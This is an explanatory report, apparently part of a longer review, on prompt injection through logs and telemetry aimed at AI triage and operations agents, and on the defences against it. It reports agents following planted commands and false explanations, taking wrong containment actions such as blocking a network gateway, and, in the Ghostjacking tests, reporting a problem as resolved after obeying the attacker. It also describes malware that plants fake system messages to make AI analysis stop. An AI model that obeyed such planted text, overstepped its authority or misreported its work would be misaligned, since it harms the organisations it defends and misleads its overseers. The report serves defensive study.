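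When the agents had permission to fix problems, they ran the planted command word for word in anywhere from 0% of trials (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B). Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o did so in a little over 50%. Telling the agents to report their findings without fixing anything reduced the rate to below 2% for every model except Llama, which still ran the command in 30% of trials.

Llama also ran dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless logs, which contained no planted text. Some of those logs described repairs that staff had already completed, and the model may have treated the descriptions as requests to repeat them. Its vulnerability to attackers was therefore partly a general tendency to run commands it read.

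Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the planted text as suspicious in 72% of trials and never ran the planted command. But it ran other dangerous commands in 19.4% of the trials with planted text, compared with none of the 50 trials with harmless logs, so the planted text still seems to have influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands in 15.6% of the trials with planted text and 18% of those without, so there is no sign that planted text made it run them more often.

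A model can recognise a possible attack and still follow the planted instructions. In another demonstration by Breitinger and colleagues, a planted note contained a request to contact an outside address, which could warn a suspect that investigators had the device. The model raised the possibility of an attack in its written reasoning but contacted the address anyway. In a third demonstration, a model left a false warning on the investigator's computer that the evidence was unreliable.

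These were single runs on a small model. In wider testing, the attacks succeeded less often against larger models, and many attempts failed because the model never opened the planted note. Both harmful actions also required the investigator to give the model tools that the basic forensic software did not include.

### Needless containment

Security agents can also do damage through the actions they take to stop an attack. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) put four models in charge of simulated incidents in which an attacker stole a password, moved through the network and tried to take data. The agents could search logs, read emails, isolate machines, block internet domains and reset accounts. Each model handled 40 incidents, all of which included planted text.

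All four models frequently took action against the wrong target:

| Model | Took any containment action | Took at least one wrong action | Wrong action, when it acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% |

The last column follows from the first two. Barnes considers Claude Sonnet 4.5 better calibrated than GPT-5.2 because it investigated for longer and took wrong actions in fewer incidents. But much of the difference in wrong actions came from incidents in which Sonnet took no containment action. When it did act, it made at least one mistake almost as often as the other models. The scoring did not penalise agents for failing to stop the attacker, so the results don't show whether Sonnet's restraint was worthwhile.

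When the models acted, they always identified the real threat, but they also mistakenly acted against other machines, accounts or domains. The agent had first looked at trusted evidence about the target in only 38% to 54% of containment actions.

Planted text probably explains only some of these errors. Text that fitted naturally into the incident led the agents to use the attacker's content in 15% to 25% of cases, while obvious overrides worked in 7% at most. Both rates are well below the rates of wrong containment. But Barnes had no comparison group without planted text, so the text may have made the agents more prone to wrong containment in ways that this measure missed. Every incident contained a real attack, so the results don't measure how often the same agents would isolate a machine in response to an ordinary false positive, which is the more common situation in a SOC.

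Nguyen tested more directly how planted text affects enforcement, using a working security system in which a language model read logs and controlled a firewall. The attacker had no access to the SOC and could only cause activity that the system would log. The undefended system took a harmful action in three of eight scenarios. In one, it blocked the organisation's own network gateway, which cut off the network.

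None of the eight attacks succeeded against a defence that required the details of every action to come from trusted fields. Eight is a small sample, and if the true success rate were 30%, all eight attacks would still fail about 6% of the time. The test also used only one model and one installation. It does show that planted text can pass from a log through to a firewall, whereas Pandey and Bhujang measured only what the model wrote.

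The damage depends on which systems the agent is allowed to act on. Addington gives the example of isolating a domain controller, a server that manages logins for a whole network. That mistake could lock out far more people than wrongly acting against one laptop.

### Ghostjacking

On 9 August 2026, Tenet Security researchers demonstrated attacks they called Ghostjacking on AI agents connected to three widely used commercial services. The services were Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, and Datadog and Sentry, which record software faults. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, an agent that read planted text in Cloudflare's logs changed the settings that direct a company's web and email traffic. In the other two demonstrations, coding agents ran the attacker's software.

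In the Cloudflare case, the firewall blocked the attacker's request, but its record of the request contained the planted text, and the agent read it when someone asked for a review. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* cites Tenet as saying that the attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent then reported the problem as resolved, so its user had no obvious reason to look further.

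SC Media names the model in those tests as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which never ran a planted command in Shah's 160 trials. The two results are compatible because the agents had different tools and the attacks asked for different things. Shah used the same set of texts against every model, while Tenet tried to make particular products fail and refined at least one attack against its target. A model's resistance to a fixed set of attacks may therefore be a poor guide to how it would fare against a determined attacker.

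In the Sentry demonstration, Sentry's AI read the false report and presented the attacker's proposed repair as its own finding. A coding agent then trusted that finding and ran the software. A SOC could have a similar problem if one agent summarises alerts and another acts on the summaries, because the second agent can't tell which words came from the attacker.

PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* describes all of these demonstrations as controlled laboratory tests, so none is evidence of a successful attack on a real victim. Tenet found at least 48 organisations, six of them in the Fortune 500, with a Cloudflare set-up that might be vulnerable, but it did not report any attacks on them.

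Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) went much further, opening with the claim that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. It later reports that 42% of them use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog, which is probably where the claim comes from. A company that uses either service is exposed to this attack only if it also lets an AI agent read the logs and act on them.

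Earlier, in June 2026, Tenet described Agentjacking, a related attack that used false error reports. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, AI assistants at more than 100 organisations ran code that Tenet had written to check whether the attack worked. This is stronger evidence than a laboratory test because the assistants were in actual use, but it was still a test rather than a criminal attack.

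Tenet sells protection against misbehaving agents, so it benefits from attention to this risk. It reported the findings to the three services in June, before presenting them, and says fixable problems were fixed. It argues that the services can't remove the underlying weakness, which exists wherever an agent reads outside data and has permission to act on it. The Agentjacking results and Shah's independent tests support that general point but don't confirm the nine-in-ten success rate.

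### Malware that targets AI analysis

Criminals and state-backed groups have started to plant text for AI readers too. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a malicious program for Macs that can steal passwords and browser data and give an attacker remote control. The program also contains 38 fake system messages that have no purpose on the victim's computer. They imitate messages an AI analysis system might receive from its own software, and report failures that never happened.

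SentinelLABS, part of the security company SentinelOne, concludes that the messages are meant to make an AI agent stop, cut short or refuse its analysis. They rely largely on false evidence, since fake signs of a failing session might lead an agent to stop without a direct order.

SentinelLABS attributes the malware, with high confidence, to a group of programs aligned with North Korea. It didn't identify a victim or test whether the messages work on any AI system. It examined the program's code without the settings that the operators would supply, so it couldn't observe a real operation. Antivirus tools on the scanning service VirusTotal did not detect the file at the time, but these were conventional scanners, so the result doesn't show whether the fake messages work.

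SentinelLABS's findings show only what the messages in the Gaslight malware were designed to do, and the malware could steal data whether or not an AI analysed it. The findings therefore don't support the claim in *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an OECD incident database, that the malware causes AI tools to misinterpret or abandon their analysis, "enabling data theft and system compromise."

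Attackers had tried this before Gaslight. SentinelLABS cites a Windows program that Check Point documented in 2025, with a single instruction aimed at AI-based detection, and two later cases in which malicious code tried to disrupt AI analysis. All of these put the text in a program file, so they bear more directly on AI systems that examine malware than on agents that triage logs. They show that some attackers now expect an AI to read what they leave behind, but no public account of Gaslight shows that its messages stopped an investigation.

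## How can a defender know that the logs are complete and unaltered?

An AI reader can ignore every planted instruction and still clear a real attack because the log itself is wrong. A record may be missing, someone may have changed or forged it, or it may accurately describe an event that an attacker staged. In the login example, the three failures would look like this:

| Failure | Login example | What can reveal it |
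|---|---|---|
| Missing record | The SIEM has no record of the successful login | A gap in the numbering, a source that has gone silent, or another system's records |
| Changed or forged record | The stored record shows a failure instead of a success | A cryptographic check or an earlier copy |
| Accurate record of a deceptive event | The intruder uses a stolen password, so the login looks like the employee's own | Other evidence about the employee or the machine |

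Cryptographic checks mainly help detect changed and forged records. They can also reveal that someone deleted a stored record, but not that a system never made one.

Some attacks don't fit neatly into one of these categories. The attacker in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) controls part of a network and can drop, delay, replay, insert or alter telemetry. A delayed record is missing until it arrives, and a replayed record was once genuine but falsely describes what is happening now.

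### Binding each record to the one before

Tamper-evident logging makes later changes detectable, usually with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. Changing one character of the data changes the value, and there is no practical way to find other data that produces the same value.

In a hash chain, the log stores a hash with each record. If $m_i$ is record number $i$ and $H$ is the hash function, then

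$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, m_i),$$

starting from a fixed value $h_0$. Each hash depends on its own record and, through the previous hash, on every earlier record.

The table shows a log with three records. The last column gives the hashes that result if someone changes record 2 to a failed login. The values are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Record | Original content | Original hash | Hash after the change |
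|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failed login | a41f | a41f |
| 2 | Successful login | 7c09 | e2b6 |
| 3 | New administrator account | 15d8 | 90c3 |

If the attacker changes only the text of record 2, an auditor who recalculates its hash gets e2b6 but finds 7c09 in the log. Deleting record 2 also breaks the chain, because record 3's hash doesn't follow from record 1's. Deleting record 3 leaves a valid chain of two records, so the auditor also needs to know where the log should end.

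Because the hash function is public, an attacker who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash after the change, and the new chain will be as consistent as the old one. The auditor can detect this only by checking the log against something the attacker couldn't change, such as a copy of 15d8 on another machine, which would reveal a change to any of the three records.

Checking an old record against a recent hash requires recalculating every hash in between. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single hash covers the whole log. Proving that one record belongs to a log of a million takes about 20 hashes. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) traces this method through Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites.

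The defender still has to trust whoever keeps the reference value. Amazon's CloudTrail service can check the integrity of cloud logs, but customers have to trust Amazon, the operator. *Agent Flight Recorder* points out that this trust model fails if the operator is a party to the dispute. That is less of a problem for a SOC worried about an outside intruder.

### Keys that change after every record

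A secret key can also stop an attacker from rebuilding the chain. With a digital signature, the logging machine signs records with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A message authentication code (MAC) is faster, but the machine and the auditor have to share a secret key. In either case, an intruder who takes over the machine may find the key and use it to make altered records pass the check.

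Forward-secure logging limits this damage by replacing the key after every record. In a simple version, the machine calculates

$$k_{i+1} = G(k_i)$$

and erases $k_i$. The function $G$ is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse. The auditor keeps a copy of the first key and can work out all the later ones.

Suppose an intruder takes over the machine just after record 3. The machine now holds only $k_4$, so the intruder can't make valid tags (the values that authenticate records) for altered versions of the first three records. But the intruder can use $k_4$ to make valid tags for record 4 and every later record, including false ones.

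*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes Nitro, a Linux logging system that uses this principle. Nitro keeps a running tag that depends on every record so far, and signs each record before queuing it for storage. Many loggers queue records unprotected, so an intruder who gains control quickly has a short time to alter them.

Nitro also encrypts the tags it stores with the log. An earlier system, KennyLoggings, left its tags readable, so an attacker could delete the latest records and pass off an older tag as the current one. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues prove that Nitro's design exposes such deletions, assuming that nobody can recover an overwritten key and that the attacker can't read the machine's secrets before gaining full control. The guarantee covers only records made before that point.

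A failed check shows that something changed, but it doesn't restore the original and may not show which record changed. QuickLog2, another earlier system, uses one tag for each batch of records, so one altered record makes the whole batch fail. KennyLoggings tags every record, which makes the change easier to locate but adds 5% to storage and 40% to running time. Nitro saves its running tag only occasionally, but the auditor can still confirm the records before the change.

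### Copying records before an intruder can reach them

A copy on a separate machine lets the defender recover the original as well as detect the change, provided that the copy leaves in time. Suppose a server sends its new records every $T$ seconds, and an intruder gains control $d$ seconds after the first suspicious record. If that record is equally likely to fall at any point in the cycle, then

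$$P(\text{copied in time}) = \min\left(1, \frac{d}{T}\right).$$

If the server sends records once a minute and the intruder needs 20 seconds to be able to alter the log, the record of the break-in has a one in three chance of being sent in time. Sending records every ten seconds would save it every time. Forward-secure tags complement frequent sending because they protect records still waiting to be sent.

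The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Best practices for event logging and threat detection* (2024), written with agencies from the US, the UK and several other countries, advises organisations to store logs centrally on a separate or segmented network and back them up. It says only staff with a justified need should be able to change or delete logs, and it recommends cryptographic checks on them in transit and in storage.

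Records can disappear from a well-protected store without any tampering. Many systems overwrite old logs when they run out of space, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that default retention periods are often too short. It can take up to 18 months to discover an incident, so an organisation that keeps logs for only 90 days may have no record of how an intruder got in.

The SIEM may also hold fewer logs than the central store. The guidance suggests filtering logs before sending them to the SIEM, to save money and capacity. A triage agent that searches only the SIEM can therefore find no trace of an event that the organisation did record.

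### What the protection costs

Protecting records takes processor time, and a logger that falls behind may discard some records. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues measured this on a 36-core machine under seven deliberately heavy workloads. They compared Nitro with QuickLog2 and with eAudit, a fast logger without cryptographic protection. They also built a version of eAudit that used Nitro's cryptographic method.

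The table shows the share of log data that each system lost in three of the tests:

| System | Protected? | Simulated mail server | File search | Compiling Linux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 94% | 98% | 31% |
| eAudit with protection added | Yes | 36% | 49% | 10% |
| eAudit | No | 1.9% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0.4% | 1.9% | 0% |

Nitro and the protected version of eAudit used the same cryptography, so the difference between them comes from the rest of their designs. In Nitro, each processor core signs its own records without waiting for the others, and records are moved to storage less often. QuickLog2 relies on Linux's standard audit software, which discards records under load.

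QuickLog2 also increased the processor time of the programs it logged by 16% to 895%. Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems in the stress tests and 2 to 10 times better in more ordinary uses such as web browsing. The developers ran these tests themselves, and losses at normal loads should be much smaller than in the table. But the tests show that adding tamper protection can make a SOC's log less complete.

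Cryptographic checks may not reveal that an overloaded logger has dropped records. If the logger drops a record before tagging it, the remaining records still pass every check. If it drops the record after tagging it, the check fails, and the auditor may mistake the overload for tampering. A logger should therefore count the records it discards and report the number.

A variant called Nitro-R removes near-identical records before signing, which reduced the overhead by another 34% on average. The developers designed it to remove only redundant records, but an auditor who relies on exact counts needs to know that it is in use.

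Specialised hardware can prevent changes to logs instead of just revealing them. HardLog and OmniLog write each record to an external device that doesn't allow rewriting. Waiting for each write slows the computer down, and the extra hardware makes the approach impractical for most cloud systems.

Smaller devices can use a protected area of their own processor to protect their logs. *EmLog* (Shepherd, Akram and Markantonakis, 2017) tested this on an inexpensive development board. The board handled 430 to 625 records a second with about one megabyte of working memory, but the protected logs took up five times as much storage as ordinary ones. A device with little storage would have to delete old records sooner or send them elsewhere.

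### What a valid log doesn't prove

None of these methods proves that an entry was true when the system wrote it. A valid tag shows only that the record has not changed since the system tagged it. The record can still contain the wrong time if the clock was wrong, or misleading text that an attacker entered in a logged field. It may be entirely false if an intruder already controlled the machine.

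A SOC that tells its triage agent "these logs are verified" could make the agent easier to deceive if it takes this to mean that their contents are true. A more accurate label would give the time when protection of the logs began and the name of the machine that produced them.

### Noticing what is missing

The simplest way to detect missing records is to number them. If a server's records jump from 500 to 503, two are missing. Numbering helps only if the server assigns the numbers before any records can be lost or removed, and it doesn't reveal events the server never recorded.

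The SOC can also compare the machines that should be sending logs with those that are. This would catch the two Active Directory servers in the earlier example that had no connection to the SIEM.

Silence from a connected machine is harder to interpret. Suppose records arrive at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per minute. The probability of receiving none for $t$ minutes by chance is

$$P(\text{silence}) = e^{-\lambda t}.$$

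For a login server that averages two records a minute, ten minutes of silence would happen by chance about once in 500 million such periods. For a machine that averages one record an hour, the chance is 85%, so the same silence is almost no evidence that records are missing. Activity also falls at night and at weekends, so the SOC should use the normal rate for that hour and day.

Machines that log little can send a heartbeat, a short message at fixed intervals that confirms the logging software is running. Several missed heartbeats in a row are worth investigating. A heartbeat doesn't confirm that the software records everything it should, but the SOC can test this by performing a harmless action and checking that the expected record arrives.

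These checks use up the alert budget too. If a SOC checks 1,000 machines every hour and each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, it will get 24 false alarms a day on average. At 13 minutes each, reviewing them would take more than five hours. Grouping machines that go silent together would help, since one broken network link can cause hundreds of these alerts.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's list of activity to investigate includes unexpected log clearing and changes to the settings of security or log-management software. The Centre also recommends logging when machines start and restart, which can explain harmless gaps, and using several accurate time sources in case the main one fails. Inconsistent clocks can make a late record look missing.

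### How much an empty search is worth

Information about missing records matters most when a triage agent searches for evidence and finds nothing. Let $p$ be the probability of an attack before the search and $c$ the probability that a real attack would have left a record the search could find. If harmless activity never produces that record, then

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-c)}{1-pc}.$$

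Suppose the agent starts with a 20% probability of an attack. The result depends heavily on whether the source was working:

| Chance that an attack would leave a findable record | Probability of an attack after an empty search |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 0%, because the source was offline | 20% |

An empty search result is strong evidence that an alert is harmless if the log source is reliable, but no evidence if the source was offline. A search tool could help prevent the wrong dismissals that Tsegai and colleagues observed by showing whether each source was connected, when it last sent data and what period its records cover.

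### Checking one source against another

Comparing logs from independent sources can reveal both missing and false records. If a laptop's log shows no connection to a server but the network equipment between them recorded one, something is wrong with the laptop's log or with the comparison. This check is useful because an intruder on the laptop doesn't automatically control the network equipment.

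Comparing sources can also reveal deception when the logs themselves are accurate. A login with a stolen password may look normal in the login server's records, but the building's entry records could show that the employee wasn't in the building. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists logins without matching physical access as an example of unusual behaviour. It also lists "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two places too far apart for someone to have travelled between them in the time between logins.

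Two sources are much more useful if they fail independently, so two dashboards that draw on the same log are effectively one source. If each source independently misses 10% of events, 1% of events are missing from both. If failures in a shared collector cause all the losses, 10% are missing from both.

A disagreement between sources doesn't show which one is right. An employee may have followed a colleague through the door without using a badge, or a remote-access service may have made a login appear to come from another country. The SOC should investigate the mismatch before acting on it, because an automatic response could lock out legitimate users.

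### Automated defenders given false signals

Researchers have studied a related problem in automated network defenders trained by reinforcement learning. Such a defender tries actions in a simulated network and learns which earn rewards. It usually receives event counts and machine states instead of text, so it isn't vulnerable to planted instructions in the way a language model is. But it still relies on telemetry to decide what is happening.

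In *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense*, Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021) trained a defender on a simulated network of ten machines. The attacker's goal was to steal valuable data. The defender received counts of events such as file transfers and failed connections, and could isolate a machine or move it to a decoy network. It earned a larger reward for trapping the attacker in the decoy network than for isolating the compromised machine, and was penalized for disrupting uncompromised machines.

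Against an attacker who used only known methods, the defender's success depended on its training method and settings. In the best runs, the attacker usually stole fake data from the decoy network. Other versions of the defender let the attacker steal the real data most of the time.

The researchers then let the attacker mix in actions that ordinary users also take. The attacker needed control of some machines in the network, but did not alter any logs or control the network's management system. The defender failed to learn a suitable policy, and the attacker stole the real data in most runs. Every record could have passed a tamper check, because the misleading activity really happened.

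The deception took place while the defender was learning, so the result doesn't show how an already trained defender would cope. It also comes from one type of attack on a very small network. The researchers present it as an illustration of the danger and report the effect in charts, without an exact success rate.

*Network Defense is Not a Game* (Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley, 2021) argues that this indirect deception is a more realistic threat than direct changes to the defender's data, which encryption and similar measures can prevent. The argument is convincing for records in transit or in storage, but less so for records from a machine that the attacker already controls, since encryption would also protect any false records that machine produces.

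Standard training may not prepare defenders for false signals. According to *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024), CybORG, a widely used training environment, always lets the defender observe the attacker's actions by default. Unless researchers change that setting, a defender trained in CybORG gets no practice with missing records.

Burbano's *Security of autonomous decision-making agents* assumes an attacker with more access, who has compromised part of the defender's infrastructure. The attacker can steer the network towards a state they choose by manipulating what the defender observes. Burbano's related paper, *WIP*, analyses this threat formally to identify which components would give an attacker the greatest advantage, so that organisations can protect those first. The published summaries of this work don't give a success rate for the attack.

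Burbano also proposes a way to detect a compromised defender. For the same kind of threat, Castro's *Agentic AI for Security* describes a detector that checks invariants, which are relationships that should always hold. For example, if the defender has isolated a machine, other equipment should stop seeing traffic from it. Continued traffic could mean that the isolation failed or that the defender is receiving false reports. This kind of check works only if the attacker doesn't also control the equipment used for comparison.

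## Which defences protect an AI that reads hostile logs?

A complete and unaltered log can still contain whatever an attacker typed into it, so a SOC has to limit that text's effect on an AI reader. It can mark or filter untrusted text, remove the text before the model reads it, restrict what the model can output, or restrict what the model is authorised to do. The table applies each defence to the login example, where the intruder chose the attempted username.

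| Layer | In the login example | What it stops | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark or filter | Label the username as untrusted, or block it if it looks suspicious | Crude, familiar instructions | Text written to get past the defence, and most false evidence | Harmless records that the filter blocks |
| Remove | Replace the username with "User 12" | Instructions and false claims in the fields it covers | Fields it doesn't cover | Lost evidence |
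| Restrict outputs | Let the model choose only from fixed answers | Attacker's text passing to a person or another agent | A wrong choice | Lost detail |
| Restrict authority | Forbid the agent to close alerts about administrator accounts | Actions that break the rules | Mistakes within the rules | More work for people |

### Agents that believed false explanations

The most useful test of these layers comes from IT operations. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) studies AI agents that find faults in online services and recommend or carry out repairs. Like triage agents, these agents start from an alert, search the telemetry and reach a conclusion.

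The attacker in the study was an outsider who could use only the services' public interface. This attacker triggered errors that put a false explanation of the fault and a harmful repair into the services' logs. One such repair was returning to an old software version with known security flaws. The researchers tested all 36 combinations of three services, two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs, running each five times. The agents chose the attacker's repair in 90% of the 180 trials. With the newer model, GPT-4.1, and the more advanced agent design, the rate was still 82%.

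The researchers tried ten standard injected instructions, three times each, on the set-up that had been easiest to mislead, and none worked. The agent recognised the text as malicious in just over half of these runs and ignored it in most of the others. It was much less suspicious of false explanations. Of the 20 false-explanation attacks that the researchers counted as failures, the agent recognised about four as malicious and ignored about seven. In the other nine, the planted text never reached the agent.

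The planted text combined false evidence with a recommended repair. It worked by supplying an answer the agent was already looking for, without telling it to abandon its task. That may be why it succeeded when Thornton's misleading comments had little effect on AI code reviewers. Another possible reason is that the reviewers could check the comments against the code.

### Marking and filtering

Pasquini and colleagues also ran three detectors on the false explanations. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 flagged none of them, and DataSentinel flagged 15%. None of the three flagged a harmless record. In *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*, Koetzle and Pasquini explain that the detectors missed these attacks because the attacks differ too much from those in their training data, not because the detectors are broken.

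Filters can also miss instructions in logs. Shah ran the 32 logs with planted commands through several commercial and open-source filters. Microsoft's flagged one, Google's flagged none, and an open-source filter flagged one along with a harmless log. All of them recognised the same text when it stood alone, so the surrounding log text apparently made it look normal. Amazon's filter doesn't inspect what an agent's tools return, so it never checked the logs.

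These were fixed tests, in which the attacks stay the same whatever the defence does. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the defence responds and revises the attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive tests of 12 published defences. The previously reported attack success rate was near zero for most of them, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

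One of the 12 defences, Spotlighting, marks which text is trusted. Attacks on it succeeded about 1% of the time in AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks for agents, and more than 95% of the time after the attacker adapted. For MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to resist planted instructions, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Adaptive attacks succeeded 71% of the time against the most resistant of four filters and more than 90% of the time against the other three.

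The gap can be smaller. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the average attack success rate across several defences on a small model rose from 21.7% in fixed tests to 41.8% in adaptive ones. The gap depends on the model and on how hard the attacker tries, so a SOC can't multiply a vendor's fixed-test result by a standard factor to correct it.

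Newer models resist planted instructions much better, but not reliably. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, used a team of cooperating AI agents to attack models in 100 scenarios. The agents tried to make the target model take one specific, harmless action unrelated to its task. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model, resisted 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios and the full budget of up to 320 attempts in 66%. The Gemini models ran without their usual external defences, so a finished product might do better.

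The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each withstood the full budget in only 1% of scenarios. SOCs that run an open-weight model on their own machines to keep attack data in-house, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2, therefore probably depend more on the other three layers.

Resistance also depends on which model runs the attack. Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 attempts in every scenario when an older Gemini model ran the attack, but not when another copy of Gemini 4 Argon did. An unchanged defence that passes a test this year could therefore fail it next year if a newer model runs the attack.

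An attacker who can try many times will often succeed even when a single attempt rarely does. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Repetition helped the attacker less than it would have if the attempts had been independent, in which case the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%.

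In most of these adaptive tests, the attacker learns how each attempt went. An outsider who plants text in a SOC's logs usually can't see the triage agent's verdict, so the rates may overstate the danger from a single intrusion. Not seeing the verdict is less of an obstacle if the product is widely sold, because an attacker may be able to study a copy of it.

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they are easy to deploy and block unsophisticated attacks. But their false positives take up analysts' time. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of the supercomputing centre's 13,800 daily alerts and a person had to review each one, the resulting 138 cases a day would leave the five analysts in the earlier example no time for anything else.

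### Removing the text before the agent reads it

Pasquini and colleagues' own defence, AIOpsShield, replaces all the outside text it can identify, without trying to decide whether it is malicious. Koetzle and Pasquini compare this to the standard advice for web applications, which is to clean any user input before acting on it.

The method relies on three properties of telemetry in IT operations:

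1. An application can produce only a limited set of record types, which the defender can list before the agent goes into use.
2. The records have a regular structure, so software can separate the outside text from the rest.
3. The agent can do its job without the outside text.

During setup, the defender sends a harmless marker through every input that outsiders can reach, then searches the telemetry for it. Any record that contains the marker can carry outside text. For each type of record, a language model then drafts a template that describes the fixed wording and the places where values vary. Software checks that the template matches several sample records and isolates the marker correctly, and requests another draft if either check fails. The researchers recommend that a person also check the templates. No outsider's text is present during setup, so an attacker can't influence the templates.

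When the agent later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield compares the records with the templates and replaces the outside text with neutral names such as "User 12". The same text always gets the same name, so the agent can still detect that one username appears in 50 records. The original records stay in the log, where analysts can read them.

Setting up AIOpsShield produced 84, 12 and 132 templates for the three services. The researchers then repeated their attacks, and none succeeded. They also gave an agent 12 repair tasks, three times each, without an attack. It completed 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it.

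This is a narrow test of how much the defence impairs the agent. All 12 tasks were variants of two faults, a missing database user and a wrong network port, which have little to do with what outsiders type. The agent also failed five tasks every time, with and without the defence, so those tasks couldn't have revealed any harm. In the other seven, it completed 18 of 21 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 with it. The defence clearly didn't impair the agent severely, but the test can't rule out a moderate loss of ability.

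The protection depends on coverage. If setup overlooks a type of record, AIOpsShield passes its outside text to the agent unchanged. Suppose a service has 132 types of record that can carry outside text, and setup has a 1% chance of missing each one, independently of the others. The probability of at least one gap is

$$1 - 0.99^{132} \approx 73\%.$$

With 12 types, it would be 11%. An attacker would still have to find the gap, and Pasquini and colleagues argue that defenders have the advantage because they can read the application's code. But a software update can add new types of record, so the defender has to repeat the setup when the software changes. A stricter version could withhold any record that matches no template. This would fail more safely, but it would also hide harmless new messages until someone wrote templates for them.

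### When the removed text is the evidence

Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work against AI-driven SOCs too, but they didn't test AIOpsShield in one. Whether the defence would work there depends on the same three properties.

Listing every type of record is harder for a SOC, which collects logs from firewalls, laptops, cloud services and many vendors' software. Structure is less of a problem, because a SIEM already converts records to a common format. The third property is the main obstacle, because text from outsiders is mostly irrelevant to the fault in IT operations, but in security it may be the attack itself.

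If the usernames were removed from the login alert, the agent could still see five failures followed by a success, the source address, and whether the attempts used one username or many. It would lose only clues in the usernames, such as whether they resemble the company's real ones.

Removal would work badly for the database alert that Banstola and colleagues described, because their agent recognised the false alarm only after looking at the actual request, which was for an ordinary image. If the agent had seen "Request 31" instead, it could not have discovered its mistake, because a real attack on the database would have looked the same.

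A SOC could therefore remove outside text for some types of alert and keep it for others. In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) propose a compromise for agents that investigate intrusions in cloud services. They divide the evidence into values that the cloud provider generated and values that the client supplied. Ordinary code links related events using only the provider's values, so an attacker can't choose text that puts an event in the wrong investigation. The model would still see the client's values, but shortened and clearly marked as data.

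Manivannan and Alharthi's prototype implements only the part of their design that links events, so no one has measured how well the whole design works. They consider the remaining parts a precondition for real use. The adaptive tests give little reason to expect marking alone to protect the model that reads the client's values.

### A separate reader with fixed answers

Another option is to have one model read the hostile text and a different one decide what to do. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) calls the first the quarantined agent and the second the privileged agent. The quarantined agent can read anything, but it may send the privileged agent only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance, none of which can carry a new instruction.

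They tested the design on three tasks:

| Task | Completed without the defence | Completed with it | Attack success without the defence | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The defence caused no measurable loss of performance when the necessary information fit into a few numbers or time slots. The bug-fixing agent, however, succeeded about a third less often, because bug reports contain details that don't fit into a list. Triage probably includes both alerts that fit this format and alerts that don't. Developing a suitable list for bug fixing also took considerable trial and error, and a SOC might need a different list for each type of alert.

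For the database alert, the quarantined reader could answer three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the request contains a database command, and choose one of eight attack types. That allows only $2^3 \times 8 = 64$ different reports, so the SOC could test in advance how the triage agent responds to each one, which would be impossible with free text. An analyst could still open the original request without the triage agent seeing it.

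But the quarantined reader may choose the wrong answer. Jacob and colleagues state that their method doesn't prevent misinformation or deception, which they treat as separate from prompt injection. Planted text could persuade the reader that a real attack contains no database command, and the privileged agent would receive a valid but false "no". This is a practical concern, because in *Poisoning the Watchtower* false authority still succeeded in a third of classifications when the model could give only fixed answers.

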